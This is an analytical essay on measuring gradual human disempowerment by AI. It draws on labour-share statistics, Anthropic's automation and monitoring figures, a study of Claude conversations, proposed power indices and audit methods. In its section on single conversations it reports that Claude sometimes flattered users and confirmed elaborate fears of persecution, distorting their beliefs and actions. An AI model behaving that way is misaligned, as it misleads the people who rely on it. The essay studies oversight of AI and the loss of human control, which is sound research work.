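Such successes barely show in the index. Rebecca Shaw, WWF's chief scientist, said that not enough was changing "to bend the global index". Any single species has very little effect on it. If all 5,790 species counted equally, the 78% growth in tiger numbers would raise the index by about 0.01%.

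## Measuring human disempowerment by AI

Ecologists who argue about the Living Planet Index still agree on what an animal population is. Human influence has no comparable unit, so anyone who wants to track its decline must first decide what it consists of and where it comes from.

### Why institutions need people

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, begins when institutions stop depending on people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. It works differently in the economy, the state and culture.

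In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. People earn money by producing things for one another, and how they spend it determines what firms produce. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy makes.

Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and officials have some discretion in applying the rules, so even a dictator has to keep many people on his side. An automated security force might carry out every order, and it could help a government stop protests before they grow.

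Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed much of the world's material, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or get richer while their share of control shrinks. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get basic necessities, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. An indicator based on living standards would detect only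 the absolute kind, and by then people might have little power left to respond.

Losses in one area can also spread to others. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits. People recover their incomes but now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

The argument may overstate how much this dependence matters compared with votes, laws and habit. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet elected governments try to win their votes. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Both examples suggest that voting can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But most pensioners once worked, today's workers expect to grow old, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, so neither example shows what would happen if institutions needed almost nobody.

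Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for each system.

| System | What people contribute | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, spending and business decisions | Labour's and AI's shares of output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision |
| Culture | Creating ideas and passing them on | The share of popular content that people create, how common and how deep relationships with AI are, and how well AI can persuade |
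| State | Taxes, administration, military service and votes | The complexity of laws, AI's role in courts, policy and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes |

Most of these figures do not exist yet. The paper also acknowledges that researchers have no outside reference point for judging how well a whole economy or culture serves people, and it leaves open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

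### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

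Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work at AL5.

The same change can look large or small depending on which share is measured. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, an increase of at least 26-fold, while the share it does not lead fell by only about a quarter, from over 99% to 74%. The cut-off between levels also matters. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. If a quarter of all tasks moved from AL3 to AL4 and nothing else changed, that share would stay the same, and the average level would rise by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 5.

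Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. A model that overestimates AI's contribution would raise the index, and switching models could change it even if nobody worked differently. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of letting AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The index also covers only one company, which is unusually keen on automation.

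Other figures in the same release may be more informative about human control. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. According to Business Today, the system flagged one to two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people reviewed about one in every one to two million this way. Employees also see agents' work as they use it, so the share people actually see is higher, but most of the monitoring is clearly automatic.

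Anthropic's Economic Index divides its customers' conversations with Claude into automation, in which a person hands Claude a task, and augmentation, in which the two work on it together. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported a first result of 57% augmentation and 43% automation. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that augmentation still made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, while automation dominated among businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic (2026) also began asking Claude to estimate, from anonymised transcripts, how complex each task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded.

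Classifying AI use as automation or augmentation doesn't show who is in control. A manager who discusses a dismissal with Claude for an hour may adopt its judgment, and this could still count as augmentation. Someone who delegates spreadsheet formatting gives up nothing important. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios that the differences between delegating a task and working on it together were "subtle and emerging".

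The mix also depends on who uses Claude. In the first edition, 37% of queries came from computing and mathematical work. In September 2025 Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from its working-age population, and Nigeria 0.2 times as much. A change in the global average could therefore come from new customers, even if nobody had changed how they used AI.

### Labour's share of income

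Labour's share of income is the part of a country's output paid to workers. It is a useful indicator because official statistics cover it over long periods and no AI company controls the result. The American share has stayed near 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a large, lasting fall would stand out.

It could also reveal a loss that workers would not notice in their pay. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60. AI then raises output to 1,000 units while labour's share falls to 12%:

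0.12 × 1,000 = 120

Workers' total pay has doubled, although their share has fallen by four-fifths. They can buy more, but they have far less influence over what the economy produces. Wages could be an even more misleading guide. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before AI can do every task.

Labour's share can also move for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher rents or weaker unions. And it can stay level while people lose control, since an official who approves AI decisions without reading them still draws a salary. To isolate AI's effect, Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to record AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's. That would require a rule for dividing a firm's revenue when people and AI systems work on the same product, and no obvious rule exists.

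### Disempowerment in single conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in individual conversations, analysing 1.5 million that consumers had with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

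Transcripts rarely reveal a person's deepest values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Doctors have this potential too, because patients rely on them to explain illnesses and prescribe drugs, but a good doctor uses this position in the patient's interest.

One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the potential for each type of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe rating was for potential distortion of reality, in 0.076% of conversations. This usually involved flattery, in which Claude confirmed what a user already believed, including elaborate fears of persecution. Severe ratings for potential distortion of value judgments and of actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than 0.01% of conversations.

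The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

Personal subjects were much riskier than technical ones. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those on software. Software made up about 40% of all use, so a drop in its share could raise the overall rate even if conversations on each subject became no riskier.

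These rates could be too high or too low. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this measure counts "moderate" as close to "severe". When events are rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce many false alarms. If the model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two-thirds of the rate for severe reality distortion. The screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which lowers the rates.

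The study also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This trend comes only from conversations that users chose to rate, and the people giving ratings may have changed. Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with more disempowering potential. A customer survey could therefore show rising satisfaction as the problem got worse.

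Sharma and colleagues measure something narrower than gradual disempowerment. Their study would detect no problem if a person thought clearly and acted on their own values but had no influence over their government. They suggest that competition could connect what they measure to gradual disempowerment. Teams of people and AI may outperform people working alone, and if those teams' output reflects human values less well, more of the world's work will reflect them less well. This is plausible, but one week of conversations cannot show whether it is happening.

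### An index of power that nobody has computed

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a composite index of who has power over whom in AI. They start with four groups: academia, civil society, governments and the technology sector. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, they define power as a relation between two groups, in which A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

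Consider a government's power over an AI company. Its bases are the resources it can draw on, such as legal authority, and its means are the ways it uses them, such as passing a law. The scope is the set of company actions that the government can affect. The degree is how much it changes the likelihood of each:

degree = P(company acts, given the law) − P(company acts, without the law)

If a law raises the chance that the company tests its model from 30% to 90% (invented figures), the degree is 0.6. The remaining dimensions are the cost to the government of exerting its influence and the cost to the company of complying.

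Each relation has six dimensions, and four groups have 4 × 3 = 12 relations, because A's power over B differs from B's power over A. That makes 72 entries, many of which contain several indicators. Kim and colleagues also consider splitting the technology sector into ten parts, which would give 13 groups, 156 relations and 936 entries.

They don't fix a formula for combining the entries. They suggest that one could in theory add up a group's power over all the others, but warn that the dimensions may not be comparable and that earlier attempts to reduce power to one number have often failed. They plan to produce a profile of each group's power, a set of scores for each relation and a written report.

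The paper recommends choosing the indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Anonymity should make it easier for a campaigner to contradict a famous professor or a large company. Nobody has computed the index. The paper covers the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on building composite indices and leaves the rest to a later project.

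Degree would be the hardest dimension to measure, since nobody can observe what the company would have done without the law. The index would also track power among groups of people, not the power of AI systems. It could show companies gaining influence over governments, but it might not detect executives, ministers and voters all losing influence because each relied on systems they could not check.

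### Using AI is not the same as losing influence

The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society, alongside recent news about gradual disempowerment. It does not combine the indicators into one score, so readers can see each area separately. But indicators of AI's influence do not directly measure what people have lost.

The main objection to most existing measures is that people often gain influence by delegating. A composer with a piano can write music that nobody could work out by singing, and a minister with good civil servants can do far more than a minister alone. If AI gives people similar help, a measure based on adoption will record a gain in influence as a loss.

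Programming is the clearest example of how people can delegate work and still control it. Checking code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But a programmer who decides what a program should do, tests it and rejects bad versions still makes the important decisions and can build more than before, so losing some fluency at typing code need not matter. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about sailors, who lose nothing essential by forgetting how to navigate by the stars if they have satellite navigation.

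*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for both sides. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson. Yet even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. The company also hired a smaller share of junior technical staff, who might otherwise have learned to check the agents' work.

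The Next Web explains the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that sped up, and s is how many times faster that part became. Suppose writing code took 70% of a programmer's time and checking it took 30%. If AI makes writing ten times faster, the whole job gets 1 / (0.3 + 0.07) = 2.7 times faster. Even if writing were instant, the job would be only 3.3 times faster. To go beyond that, the programmer has to check faster or check less. Competition may tempt a company to check less, and delegation can then begin to weaken control.

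Suppose a ministry uses AI to decide disability claims. At first, officials check every recommendation. As claims increase, they check fewer, and the experienced officials retire. The ministry makes the rules more complicated because the system can handle them, and when a claimant complains, another AI system explains the decision. The minister can still legally overturn any decision but cannot tell which ones are wrong.

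| | Programmer | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work AI does (invented) | 80% | 80% |
| Can people set the goal? | Yes | Formally |
| Can they find a serious mistake? | Usually, by testing the program | Rarely |
| Can they overrule the system? | Yes | Legally, but seldom in practice |
| Could they do without it? | Yes, more slowly | No |

An adoption index can give a ministry and another AI user the same score even if only the ministry has lost much influence. Adoption can still serve as an early warning, because people cannot lose control to systems that nobody uses. Researchers can use the index to decide which cases to examine, but they need other evidence to determine whether people have lost influence in those cases.

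### Can people still overrule the system?

Interviews are one way to get that evidence. A researcher could ask officials when they last rejected a recommendation, how they knew it was wrong and what happened afterwards. The answers could show whether "human approval" involves careful review or only clicking a button. But people often misjudge their own use of AI. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

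Counting how often people overrule the system seems more objective, but a low count is ambiguous. If officials reverse one decision in 1,000, the system may be excellent, or the officials may have stopped checking its decisions. Anthropic's monitor blocked one action in 47,000, which is ambiguous in the same way.

Planted mistakes can help to separate these explanations. An auditor could insert 100 wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the officials catch. If they caught 60, the 95% margin of error would be roughly

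1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.096

or about ten percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a ministry that catches most mistakes from one that catches almost none. The auditor would have to correct the planted mistakes before any claimant suffered from them.

A ministry could also switch the system off for a week and handle a sample of claims without it. Officials would work more slowly, so the test should be whether they could reach sound decisions at all. A hospital or power grid might need a simulated shutdown instead.

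Auditors who run such tests can only plant mistakes they have thought of, and officials who know about the test will look harder for a while. A ministry might also train staff to pass the test and neglect everything else, an example of Goodhart's law. Finding a mistake achieves little if the institution responds too slowly, or refuses to admit the fault because it fears being sued. Auditors therefore need to track each planted mistake until someone corrects it.

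### A toy index with three answers

Suppose researchers had reliable measures of labour's share of income, the share of popular culture that people create, and the share of government decisions that officials can check, and wanted to combine them. Each measure starts at 1. In this invented example, after ten years labour's share of income has fallen to 0.90, people's share of culture is still 1.00, and the share of decisions that officials can check has fallen to 0.25, a quarter of its starting level.

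The arithmetic mean is

(0.90 + 1.00 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.72

which is a fall of 28%. The geometric mean is

∛(0.90 × 1.00 × 0.25) = 0.61

which is a fall of 39%. If the index simply reported the worst component, the fall would be 75%. All three calculations are correct and use the same data.

The formulas differ in how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. This becomes clear if a government can raise only one component by 0.05.

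| Formula | Total fall | Gain from raising income to 0.95 | Gain from raising checkable decisions to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 28% | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Geometric mean | 39% | 1.1 points | 3.8 points |
| Worst component | 75% | 0 points | 5.0 points |

If the index used the arithmetic mean, a government could raise its score by making whichever improvement was cheaper. With the geometric mean, an improvement of a given size would raise the score most in the weakest area. With the worst-component rule, only improvements in that area would raise it.

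A single formula covers all three:

M = ((x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + x₃ʳ) / 3)^(1/r)

The x values are the components, and r determines how much they can compensate for one another. Setting r to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0, and the worst component as r becomes more negative. At r = −1, the fall is 51%. The right value of r can't be measured, because the choice depends on how bad it is to lose influence over the state while keeping it elsewhere.

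Kulveit and colleagues' argument supports a low value. If a loss of power over the state can lead to losses in the economy and culture, high scores in those areas may not last. But the worst-component rule would give the same result whether only one area or all three had fallen to 0.25. The rule also makes the index depend on one measure, which may be the least reliable.

Choosing the weights also requires judgment. If government counted for half of the arithmetic mean and the other two areas for a quarter each, the fall would be 40%, almost the same as with the unweighted geometric mean. Two teams could therefore agree on the headline figure but disagree about why it was right.

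As in the wildlife data, one steep decline can pull down the whole average. Without the government component, the geometric mean falls by only 5%. Publishing the components would let readers see this, but they would also need to know the original levels. A drop from 80% of decisions to 20% and a drop from 4% to 1% both give a value of 0.25, although the first is a far greater loss. An average for "people" can also hide which people have the influence. Labour's share would not change if the highest-paid executives gained as much as other workers lost.

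### Who would collect the data?

AI companies have the best records of how people use their systems and the strongest reasons to present them favourably. Outside access helps only if evaluators can report what they find, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could check the R&D Automation Index against the original records, but they would also need a common method and the same access at other companies to compare them.

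No company could supply all the measurements. Statistical offices already track labour income, and public auditors could plant mistakes in ministries if the law allowed it. Kim and colleagues would give their index to a group from universities, industry, government and civil society, ideally within the AI Index at Stanford University. The AI Index is already established, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep up.

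Choosing a baseline is urgent because some of the data cannot be collected later. The year 2022 would be a natural baseline, since ChatGPT came out that November, and the income statistics go back much further. But Sharma and colleagues' trend starts in late 2024 and the R&D Automation Index in February 2026. Nobody can now test how many planted mistakes a ministry would have caught in 2022. With every year of delay, institutions will rely more on AI by the time the first baseline is measured.

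The baseline would not be an ideal, because computer programs already recommended products and traded shares before 2022, and many people had little influence for reasons unrelated to AI. Kim and colleagues do not want every group to have equal power, since a government should have more power than a company to make rules. An index can show a change from the baseline, but people still have to decide whether the change is bad.

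Researchers would also have to decide what counts as recovery. If AI kept making 80% of a ministry's recommendations but officials regained the ability to find and correct the AI's mistakes, an adoption index would show no improvement, even though the officials had recovered much of their influence. If the state replaced lost wages with a generous payment, household incomes would recover, but people would still depend on a government that could do without their work. And if the ministry switched the system off after ten years, AI's share of its decisions would drop to zero, even if none of the remaining staff knew how to decide claims.
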